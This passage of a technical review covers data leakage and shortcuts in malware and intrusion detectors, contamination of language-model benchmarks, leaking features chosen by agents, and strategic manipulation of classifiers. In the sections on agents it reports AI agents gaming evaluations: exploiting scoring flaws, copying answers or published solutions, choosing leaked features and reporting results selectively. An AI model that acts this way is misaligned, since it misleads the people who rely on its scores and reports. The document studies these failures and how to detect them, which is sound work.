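Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version with the same title, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They tested DREBIN and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, after training both on 2014 and leaving them unchanged for the next four years:

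| Test | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random folds over all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AUT of F1, first three months of 2015 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| AUT of F1, all 48 months | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| AUT of F1, last three months of 2018 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Kan and colleagues state that performance can fall by up to 50% once the bias is removed. The fall is about 41% for DREBIN and 42% for DeepDrebin when measured by AUT over the 48 months, and 45% and 57% when measured by a single F1 score for the whole test period. DREBIN's recall averaged 0.39 over the four years, so it missed most of the malware.

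These falls combine two effects. Random folds give the model information about future malware, which is leakage. The model also gets worse as malware changes, and retraining it every month would reduce that decline. The figures for early 2015 come closer to isolating the leakage, because little time has passed since training. They suggest that leakage accounts for roughly a tenth of a point in F1, though part of that may be because the random folds had more training data.

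Taking malware and harmless apps from different periods can bias a detector's score in either direction. In the original study, it raised DREBIN's F1 from a realistic 0.58 to 0.77, but in the larger study it lowered the F1 from 0.47 to 0.30. A faulty test can therefore also lead a company to reject a useful detector.

Evaluating a detector without leakage lets an operator weigh missed malware against false alarms. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in DREBIN's training data to 95%, average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.75, but false alarms over the four years rose from 3,201 to 48,891. A company that saw only the random-fold F1 of 0.85 wouldn't know about this trade-off. With the recall and false-alarm figures, it could reasonably choose either version or decide that neither is good enough on its own.

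Even these tests may somewhat overstate how well the detectors perform. Both studies left out apps that one to three virus scanners had flagged, about 9% of the collection in the later study, because the detectors' designers had used different cut-offs for malware. Arp and colleagues say researchers must not remove uncertain cases from the test data, since a live detector has to classify them too. The projects share several authors. The rule about age also considers only the apps' dates, not when their labels became reliable. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle, so a company training a detector in January 2015 would not have had reliable labels for much of 2014.

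### Addresses, ports and recording dates in network traffic

Goldschmidt and Chudá report that most public datasets for network intrusion detection come from laboratory testbeds because real traffic contains private information. In a testbed, researchers often launch attacks from a few fixed machines at scheduled times. The dataset then contains each attacking machine's address and schedule along with the attack.

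*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) audited a recent dataset of 3.6 million flows, which are summaries of connections between devices. Excluding one type of attack that redirects other devices' traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. The dataset's creators also recorded each type of attack in a separate time period.

The researchers trained four kinds of model with different sets of features and tested them on recording sessions that the models had not seen. The scores are the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless traffic, in percent:

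| Features | LightGBM (boosted trees) | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 88.36 | 89.11 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
| The same without device addresses | 88.07 | 89.09 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Traffic behaviour only, such as packet sizes and timing | 92.58 | 92.59 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 | 97.37 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

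Removing the addresses alone barely changed the scores. Removing the port numbers and protocol details as well raised them, which suggests that the models had relied on those fields in ways specific to the testbed. The rise is uncertain because it is smaller than the spread between the three random splits, which was 6 to 8 points for most of these results.

Timestamps gave the tree models nearly perfect scores. They raised LightGBM's recall for the traffic-redirecting attack from 36% to 99.5%. A decision tree can isolate the period of a particular attack by selecting flows that began between two times. In a linear model, a later timestamp can only raise the score throughout or lower it throughout, which helps little when attacks and quiet periods alternate. A real attacker would evade this shortcut without trying, because the attack would happen on a different date.

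When the four models used only behavioural features, their average scores rose, but they caught no DNS beaconing. In this attack, an infected device contacts its controller through small, regular requests that look like ordinary look-ups of web addresses. With all features except timestamps, three of the models had caught 28% of these flows. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the behavioural features also excluded ports and protocol details, so the comparison doesn't show which of the missing fields mattered. If it was the address, an attacker could evade the detector by using another machine.

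Random splits raised LightGBM's recall by as much as 14 points, from 79.65% to 93.65%, because flows from the same recording session were in both the training and test sets. The average F1 stayed at 88% because false alarms also rose. An operator needs an accurate recall figure to predict how many attacks the detector will miss, but would not notice the inflation by looking only at F1.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for shortcuts in 19 datasets of encrypted traffic, where a classifier can't read the content and has to rely on other information. On six of them, they masked particular fields and measured the accuracy of NetMamba, a pre-trained neural network:

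| Dataset (number of classes) | All fields | Random addresses and ports | Server name removed | TCP timestamps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021, apps (20) | 94.72% | 91.64% | 92.94% | 93.33% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3, apps (18) | 98.91% | 98.12% | 98.62% | 98.39% |
| ISCXVPN2016, kinds of traffic (13) | 88.47% | 78.21% | 88.58% | 87.08% |
| SurfsharkVPN, apps (30) | 96.19% | 91.55% | 97.76% | 95.85% |
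| USTC-TFC2016, malware and harmless programs (20) | 97.99% | 97.32% | 98.40% | 98.40% |
| Ransomware (10) | 39.05% | 25.52% | 37.85% | 40.75% |

Masking addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets. On the ransomware data, where random guessing would be 10% accurate, the network lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Masking the other fields had mixed effects. Wang and colleagues write that removing server names also lowers accuracy consistently, but NetMamba improved on three of the six datasets in their own results.

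The researchers split individual flows at random, so the classifier could still score well by using the kind of session-specific pattern that Roy and Minu found. A small fall therefore doesn't mean that the classifier has learned something durable.

### How explanation methods exposed the shortcuts

A linear model such as DREBIN's gives each feature a weight, and the features with the largest weights are the ones the model relies on most. Inspecting these weights is enough to reveal a shortcut like the play.google.com one. Neural networks don't have a single weight for each feature, so researchers need a separate method to explain their predictions.

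Arp and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to VulDeePecker, a network for finding security flaws in source code. The method works back through the network's layers, dividing the output among the inputs, to give each word or symbol in the code a relevance score. They took the ten most relevant symbols from each training example and counted which ones recurred. Brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers ranked near the top, although brackets and commas are common in both safe and unsafe code.

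They had also inspected the data and found that some sizes of buffer (a block of memory that a program reserves) occurred almost only in safe code. Of 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in safe examples. They concluded that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of such artefacts. The relevance scores don't prove that the network used the sizes themselves, because preprocessing had replaced the numbers with placeholders.

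A linear classifier that used only runs of three symbols caught 96.3% of the flaws at a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, while VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. So the ability of VulDeePecker's neural network to follow the order of a whole code fragment brought no visible benefit on this dataset.

The same comparison worked for Kitsune, a network intrusion detector that computes 115 features per packet and feeds them to a set of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in each ten-second window. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the normal counts lie, the rule raises an alarm when the count falls outside

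$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1),\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\,\big].$$

On a recording of the Mirai malware spreading among household devices, a rule based on packet counts caught 99.6% of malicious packets at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the Kitsune detector caught 88.2%. The attack sent so many packets that counting them was enough to detect it. An operator therefore has little reason to expect from these scores that either detector would notice an intruder who sends less traffic.

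Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, found something similar in detectors that track which programs start other programs or open files. They chose thresholds without using the test period, and compared learned detectors with a list of the program names and locations in the training data. On four datasets, raising an alarm for anything not on the list matched or beat the selected learned detectors on key measures. An attacker could defeat the list by giving a malicious program a name and location that are on it. The learned detectors may use other signals, but we can't tell from the scores on most of these datasets. On the dataset with the most detailed records, the researchers' own, more complex model did clearly better than the other learned detectors.

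Wang and colleagues searched the data directly, because an explanation of one model may miss a shortcut that another model would use. For each field $X$ and the class label $Y$, they computed the adjusted mutual information

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - E[I(X;Y)]},$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the class, $E[I]$ is the reduction expected by chance, and $H$ is the uncertainty in the field or the class on its own. A value near 0 means that the field reveals no more than chance would, and 1 means that it determines the class. Addresses and ports ranked high in all three kinds of task.

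A high value only makes a field a candidate. Wang and colleagues point out that a server's name can be a legitimate clue for identifying an app but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware writers can keep changing the name.

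## Leakage in tests of language models and in pipelines written by AI agents

Leakage in a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, still means information that the model would not legitimately have when it must answer. A fraud detector learns from a table of payments that its engineers chose, but a language model learns from text taken from much of the web, and many such models can also search the web while answering. The training data may therefore include the test itself, and a "feature" can be anything the model can look up.

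*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) adapts the definition to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by running code and using other tools. A test leaks if the agent can get information about the task that it would not have for a genuinely new one. The agent may still look things up. For example, a programmer with a new bug can read all the existing documentation, but not a published fix, because nobody has written one yet.

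### Test questions in the training data

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark is contaminated if a model has trained on its tasks or answers. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming benchmark, has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 public software projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. The original fixes and the projects' release notes are public.

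In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create. It gave two reasons, contamination and faulty tests, with different evidence for each.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and another model judged how much task-specific information the responses contained. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 knew the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, a further judge model checked the strongest cases for this. In one of those cases, Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's identification number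 and returned both the description and the repair.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks was contaminated or estimate how much contamination raised the scores.

The figures in the announcement concern faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail.

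Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, but contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests. In one task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the setting. A model that hadn't memorised this could write a correct repair and still fail. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. For a model scoring close to 83.6%, recalling what the faulty tests require is one of the few ways left to gain points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

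Contamination doesn't always have a visible effect. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, gave agents 75 old Kaggle contests and counted how often an agent would have won a medal. To find out whether GPT-4o did better on contests it had read about, they measured its familiarity with a document as the average probability it gave to each successive word or piece of a word, $w_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

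Familiarity with the contest pages and the most popular discussions did not correlate with performance. The researchers also rewrote the descriptions to hide which contest each came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and in 8.4% with the disguised ones.

However, the standard errors are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the data are compatible with a true loss of more than two points, about a quarter of the medals. The test also disguised only the contest descriptions, so a model might still recognise a contest from its data. GPT-4, an earlier model, could continue the table from a well-known beginners' contest about the Titanic after seeing a few rows. Chan and colleagues do not claim that their result will hold for later models.

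An easier check is to withhold the data. *DSGym* (2026) did this on three benchmarks of questions about data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData, so the agents kept more than half of their accuracy on the last two without seeing the files. Some of that accuracy may come from contamination, and some from ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that taller people tend to weigh more. The result therefore casts doubt on what the questions measure, but doesn't prove that they leaked.

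### Answers within the agent's reach

A model that never saw a question in training can still find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, examined the logs of agents that search the web. For about 3% of the questions in three widely used benchmarks (Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA), the agents found the benchmark itself, with answers, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. They often wrote in their reasoning that they had found it.

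When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole score is roughly

$$0.03 \times 0.15 = 0.0045,$$

or less than half a point. That is little for most purposes, although Han and colleagues note that a single point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. Their further experiments suggest that Hugging Face isn't the only source, so the figure from blocking one site may be too low.

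Leakage can be far more common in research tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks for shortcuts that the test's design had left open. Agents used one in 331 of 494 runs on Frontier Science, mostly by finding the paper behind the task and copying its solution. They did so in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab and in at most 21.7% of runs on each of the other 13 benchmarks, five of which had no such runs. For five of the 15 benchmarks, the sample contained only runs already marked as suspicious, so the percentages are a poor basis for comparing benchmarks.

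Coding tasks can contain the answer even when the agent has no web access. A code repository stores each change as a commit. To set a task, a test designer copies a repository and restores the visible files to their state on the day before a bug fix. If the copy keeps the full history, the fix is still there as a later commit, and an agent that lists all commits will see it. Deleting the later commits prevents this leak. Reports of tasks with this flaw appeared in September 2025. The recomputed disputes field has much the same flaw.

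A designer who uses public software must also keep the agent away from other copies of it. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair faults in running systems, blocks code-hosting sites and plants new faults that have no published repair. Blocking alone makes the test less realistic, because an agent without web access differs somewhat from the one people will use. New faults avoid that problem, but someone has to invent them.

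A benchmark's task files can leak the answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a critique of a benchmark whose evidence files were supposed to contain only tables and figures. One file contained a note listing which requested comparisons were missing, which was what the agents were supposed to work out. Simple agents reached the maximum score, though the benchmark's designers had expected them to score below 0.6.

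A hint in the task isn't necessarily a leak. In one kind of coding test, the agent reads a bug report and has to find the file that needs changing. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that 63 of 199 reports in a benchmark named a correct file, as did 57 of 199 comparable reports from outside the benchmark. People who report bugs often name the file, so an agent in real use would get the same help. Without the comparison group, an auditor could easily have mistaken these hints for leaks and reported that nearly a third of the benchmark was compromised.

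### Forecasts of events the model has read about

Tests of forecasting face the no-time-machine requirement directly. Suppose a researcher asks a model to predict, as of 1 March 2025, whether a central bank will cut interest rates that month. If the model's training text runs to the end of 2025, it has probably read the answer. Telling it to ignore everything after 1 March doesn't remove that text from what it has learned. Let $t$ be the supposed date of the forecast, $c$ the date of the latest training text, and $e_k$ the time when page $k$ of the search results last changed. A clean test then needs

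$$c \le t \quad \text{and} \quad e_k \le t \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Search engines that filter by date generally use the date attached to a page, which can be earlier than $e_k$. A news article from February may include a correction added in April, and the page around it may show today's headlines. An archived copy saved before $t$ is safer, for the same reason that a saved record of each payment is safer than the current table.

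*BioStudyBench* (2026) tests agents on 25 biomedical studies published after the models' training cutoffs. It acknowledges that date filters and blocked sites can't guarantee that every source is free of answers. Once new models train on text from after September 2026, their training data may include these studies, and the designers will have to replace them with newer ones.

A financial backtest checks a trading strategy on past prices. If a language model picks the shares, only the months after its training text ends give a clean test. Suppose a model picks shares from each month's news from January 2020 to December 2025, and its training text ends in June 2025. Only the last six of the 72 months are clean. In the other 66, the model may draw on training text that reports which companies later failed, even if every article it is given has the right date.

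Six months is also too short to judge the strategy. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the yearly volatility. With $T$ years of data, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 1.4 for half a year. A six-month test therefore could not distinguish a strategy with a respectable true ratio of 1 from one with a ratio of 0. The researcher has to accept leakage in a longer test, accept an inconclusive short test, or wait for more data.

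Agents can introduce look-ahead on their own when they build a trading strategy. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which has agents turn financial research reports into trading signals, uses a language model to check each run for look-ahead and other failures. Humans have not yet reviewed the model's judgments.

An agent's memory can also cause leakage. Some agents keep notes from one task to use on the next, as people learn from experience. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* doesn't count this as leakage in itself, but warns that an agent may solve an older contest using notes from a newer one that grew out of it. Agents should therefore get the tasks in chronological order.

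### Agents that choose the features

An agent that builds a prediction model makes the decisions that engineers made in the earlier examples, and it can make the same mistakes. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports tests of two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The problems included looking at test data during training, which is a form of data leakage, and reporting results selectively.

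Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, measured how often agents choose leaking features. The main task uses simulated hospital admissions, about 8% of which end in death, and the model must predict those deaths at admission. The table also has columns for the length of the stay, the procedures performed and complications that arose later. These are available in the stored records, but not when the patient arrives. The agents inspected the data with code and then chose features and a model, ten times under each instruction:

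| Instruction to the agent | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the AUC; no prediction time given | 10 of 10 leaked | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with a warning that a program will check for leaks | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Maximise the AUC, but revise the choice until it passes the check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

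A dash means the researchers did not run that condition. They ran the two older models in August 2026, and the raw logs of those runs no longer exist. They ran the newer models in September with full logs.

The meaning of the first row is debatable. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the prediction time, and the agents weren't told it. Bao and colleagues therefore call this a badly specified objective and claim nothing about the agents' intentions. Still, a careful analyst would have asked why anyone would want to predict a death from the final length of the stay. In a separate chat test, Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak under either instruction, so the behaviour isn't universal even among current models.

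The second row shows whether agents followed an explicit rule. The newer models had no leaks in ten runs, but their true leak rate could still be as high as 31%. The two groups also differ in more than the model, so the improvement may have other causes.

A simple program can produce the result in the first row without a language model. Bao and colleagues also ran forward selection, which repeatedly adds whichever feature raises the validation score most and uses no knowledge of hospitals. It selected every leaking feature in all ten runs, adding the first one at about the third step.

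The leaks were also hard to see in the AUC. In real records of 430,731 admissions to an American hospital, 2% of which ended in death, leaking features raised the AUC by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. AUPRC averages precision (the share of flagged patients who die) as the threshold for flagging falls and the model catches more of the deaths.

A made-up example shows why AUC and AUPRC can differ so much. Of 1,000 patients, 20 die, and a model that ranks patients by risk puts one of the 20 at every fifth place in the top 100. On average, 42 of the 980 survivors rank above a patient who died, so the AUC is $1 - 42/980 \approx 0.96$, while precision is 20% at each death. A leak that moves all 20 deaths to the top raises the AUC by 0.04 and the AUPRC from 0.2 to 1. An engineer who waits for a suspiciously large jump in AUC would miss it. Switching to AUPRC makes the leak easier to notice but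 doesn't discourage its use. Forward selection picked the same leaking features when it maximised AUPRC.

Giving the columns misleading names made no difference to the program. Forward selection still chose length of stay when it was renamed "severity index". A filter that searched for forbidden names caught every leak before the renaming but none afterwards. LeakBench's own check traces each column back to its sources. It counts a column calculated from several others as available only if all of them are, and rejects a calculated column with no declared source.

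The check doesn't verify the sources the agent declares, so a false declaration gets through. It also doesn't detect leakage from preprocessing in the agent's code, which requires the code analysis described earlier. No independent clinical experts have reviewed its rules. On the main task, the researchers set the strength of the leaks themselves, though they based it on real hospital data and found the same pattern in two sets of real records.

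Other studies of research agents report high failure rates, but these are not leakage rates. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs by eight models and found what it calls circular validation, a fault related to leakage but broader, in 69% of them. In *Beyond Execution* (2026), 17 of 30 attempts to reproduce experiments departed from the proper method, but 16 of those 17 did not finish running, usually because they lacked computing power.

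### Why choosing by score rewards leakage

A company can have many AI agents each build a fraud detector and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose ten agents each deliver one, the detectors' true AUCs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one detector, no better than the rest on average, has a leak that adds 0.07 to its test AUC. That detector will have the highest score about 96% of the time. If the leak adds only 0.02, roughly what Roth and Sharma measured for target encoding, the detector will still score highest about a third of the time, compared with a tenth without the leak. The more agents the company tries, the more likely it is that at least one detector has a leak. If the company then trains new agents to imitate those that built the top-scoring detectors, it may teach them to introduce leaks.

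METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Counting those seven as successes would have been enough to put the model well above human experts. The same paper describes a study in which a user watched only the score on a public file with known answers and kept pressing the agent to raise it. Agents raised it mostly by copying the answers into their predictions or training on them, which did not improve the score on a hidden file.

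Hidden test data catch that kind of cheating. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps the agent away from the test set, has a separate agent compute the score with standard code, and has another check the run for signs of gaming. *NatureBench* (2026) also disables web search and rejects invalid submissions afterwards, although the inputs in a few of its tasks still reveal part of the answer. Hidden test data don't catch leakage through LeakBench's columns, however, because length of stay is also recorded for the hidden patients.

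Someone has to judge how the agent worked as well as how it scored. *AdaPRA* (2026) grades each step of a data science agent's work against a list of criteria. One criterion is whether the agent investigated a validation score that was suspiciously better than all the others. Another is whether it submitted the model with the best validation score. If the suspicious score comes from a leak, an agent that meets only the second criterion will submit the leaky model, so it has to investigate before it chooses.

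Adding up such criteria into one grade would let an agent make up for a leak with good marks elsewhere. Bao and colleagues therefore keep leakage as a separate pass-or-fail condition. A company can do the same by rejecting every detector that uses a value unavailable at checkout and comparing scores only among the rest.

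## Features an adversary can influence

A company that rejects every detector with a leaked feature still has to check the features that remain. All of them exist at checkout, but a thief may be able to choose some of their values. Whether the thief bothers depends on the gain from a better decision, on the manipulation cost, and on a constraint, since the changed payment must still serve the thief's purpose. If $x$ stands for a party's original features and $x'$ for the changed ones, the party makes the change when

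$$c(x, x') < G \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in F(x),$$

where $c$ is the manipulation cost, $G$ is the gain, and $F(x)$ contains the feature values that the party can produce without defeating its own purpose.

The same feature can be manipulable in one situation and safe in another, depending on whether the attacker gains more than the manipulation costs. Suppose a thief can take over an old customer account for $50. That is worth paying to get a laptop that resells for $400 but not a gift card worth $30, so checking account age protects the gift cards but not the laptops. The cost also includes whatever the thief gives up to avoid detection. A thief who planned $600 of fraudulent purchases but stops at $210 to stay under a cut-off gives up $390.

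Manipulability, leakage and shortcuts are separate faults, and a feature can have any one of them alone:

| Feature of a payment | Leaked? | Shortcut? | Can the thief change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute count, recomputed later | Yes | No | No |
| Version number of the company's record format | No | Yes | No |
| Device identifier | No | No | Yes |

In a fraud detector, a version number becomes a shortcut if the team took its examples of fraud from an old computer system and its genuine payments from the replacement. The number then separates the classes perfectly and is available at checkout, but has nothing to do with fraud. A device identifier is real evidence because thieves reuse devices, but only until they learn to reset the identifier. A feature can also be both a shortcut and easy to manipulate, as the address play.google.com was in Arp and colleagues' experiment.

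### Strategic classification

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to select applicants. Parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between an operator and the people it judges.

The operator moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which gives $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. A person with features $x$ then chooses the features to present,

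$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \big[f(y) - c(x, y)\big].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes their features if they can reach an accepted position at a cost below 2. The operator wants $f(\Delta(x))$, the decision on the features the person presents, to match the person's true class, which depends on the original features $x$. The operator moves first, so it can account for these responses when choosing a rule.

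The case of a single feature shows what such a rule does. Set the gain from acceptance to 1, let each unit of change cost $c$, and suppose that people above a threshold $\tau$ deserve acceptance. If the operator accepts everyone who presents at least $\tau$, a person below it moves up when

$$c\,(\tau - x) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad x > \tau - \frac{1}{c}.$$

Everyone within $1/c$ of the threshold $\tau$ gets in. The operator can respond by raising the threshold to $\tau + 1/c$. Only people who started above $\tau$ can still reach it, so the decisions are correct again. But deserving people between $\tau$ and $\tau + 1/c$ now have to manipulate their features too, or be turned away.

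Suppose a loan is worth 100 to an applicant, the proper cut-off is a score of 600, and faking one point costs 2. If the lender raises the cut-off to 650, a qualified applicant with a true score of 610 must spend 80 to fake the other 40 points. If true scores are evenly spread between 600 and 650, qualified applicants in this range spend an average of 50 each, half of what the loan is worth to them.

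This repair works only if faking a point costs every applicant the same. An applicant who pays 1 per point can raise his score from 560 to 650 for 90 and get a loan he shouldn't have. Another applicant, who would have to pay 4 per point, starts at 620 and gives up because the missing 30 points would cost her 120. She is wrongly refused a loan, and no single cut-off corrects both errors.

With many features, the difficulty of finding a good rule depends on the form of the cost. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs,

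$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\},$$

where $c_2(y)$ is the price of reaching position $y$ and $c_1(x)$ is what the starting position is already worth. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. Under such costs, everyone who manipulates heads for the same accepted position, the one with the lowest $c_2$. Who gets in then depends only on whether $c_1(x)$ is high enough, however elaborate the classifier is. For general costs, the researchers prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

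They tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer could easily change some attributes of a review, but removing a link to malware would defeat the spam's purpose, so they assigned that change a high cost. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers manipulated the reviews only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) used this setting again, but with nonlinear instead of linear costs. A classifier that ignored manipulation was 81% accurate on unmanipulated data but only about 54% accurate once the simulated spammers responded, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained with the correct cost function recovered to about 80% in many of the settings. But the simulated spammers followed the cost function exactly, which real spammers may not do.

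People change their answers when a decision depends on them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to seem poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

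### Gaming and real improvement

People can respond to a rule by gaming it, which changes a feature but not the outcome being predicted, or by improving, which changes both. A student who studies for an exam improves because she learns something. If the payment company charges merchants according to their fraud rate, a merchant can lower its rate by checking customers' identities, which prevents fraud, or by spreading its sales over several merchant accounts, which only makes the fraud harder to see.

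An operator who does not distinguish gaming from real improvement will either raise the threshold against people who have improved or reward people who have faked it. Björkegren and colleagues say their model covers only gaming and would not apply to a student who improves by studying.

Gaming can help the operator if it is easier for the people the operator wants to select. Suppose a lender scores applicants higher for keeping a detailed household budget. Keeping the budget may do nothing for repayment, but if careful borrowers find it easier, the lender can use it to identify them. Björkegren and colleagues constructed a simulation in which manipulation improved prediction for this reason. An operator relying on this effect has to know who finds the manipulation easy, which usually takes an experiment.

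### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere use records of phone use to decide on small loans, and borrowers learn which habits raise their loan limits. To measure this kind of manipulation, Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app that recorded phone use and paid rewards based on it, and ran an experiment with 1,557 people.

According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the later version of the study, the participants were adults with smartphones who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each week, the app gave every participant a randomly chosen task:

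- In a control week, the participant received a small payment and had no reason to behave differently.
- In a simple task, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent after 6 pm, or deducted money for it.
- In a complex task, it paid up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from the participant's phone use that he or she was, for example, a high earner.

The simple tasks measured manipulation costs. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour from its natural level $\underline{x}$ to $x$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}k(x-\underline{x})^2$. A person who earns $\beta$ for each unit then does best by choosing

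$$x = \underline{x} + \frac{\beta}{k}.$$

How much participants respond to a random reward therefore gives the cost $k$. It was 0.035 cents for sending a text message, 0.48 cents for making a call and 1.11 cents for receiving one. These costs imply that a reward of one cent each would lead to about 29 more texts sent a week, two more calls made and one more received. Receiving texts was almost as easy to manipulate as sending them (0.037 cents), perhaps because participants could ask friends to write.

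Some estimates, such as the one for the share of time spent near the research centre, run into the millions or billions, which means that participants hardly responded to the reward that week. A person with more at stake might still be able to change these features.

A standard model learns from unmanipulated behaviour. The researchers' robust rule is also a weighted sum of behaviours, but they chose its weights $\beta$ and constant $\alpha$ to minimise the error after everyone has responded,

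$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\; E\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \beta^{\top}(\underline{x} + C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct decision and $C$ is the matrix of costs, which can differ between people. If everyone found manipulation equally easy, all scores would rise by the same amount and the constant could absorb the rise. The damage comes from differences between people, because the rule then partly rewards skill at gaming. Participants who called themselves tech-savvy found it easier to change their behaviour, though most of the differences in ability had no such visible explanation.

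In the complex tasks, some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others received the whole formula in words, with sliders for working out their pay, so they knew, for instance, that ten more calls would earn them 5 shillings. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that disclosure worsened the performance of standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 points) and of robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The robust approach reduced this loss by 59%, but with a standard error of 18.7 points, the true reduction could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of it.

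The benefit also depends on what the rule predicts. The appendix gives the errors that the fitted model of behaviour predicts for two outcomes, in dollars:

| Rule | Income, rule secret | Income, rule disclosed | Intelligence, rule secret | Intelligence, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.572 | 3.876 | 4.972 | 4.988 |
| Robust, costs from the experiment | 3.584 | 3.591 | 4.973 | 4.975 |
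| Robust, costs from a survey | 3.577 | 3.644 | 4.982 | 4.989 |

For income, anticipating manipulation adds almost no loss while the rule is secret and avoids nearly all of the loss when the rule becomes known. For intelligence, revealing the rule causes hardly any loss, so anticipating manipulation has little benefit.

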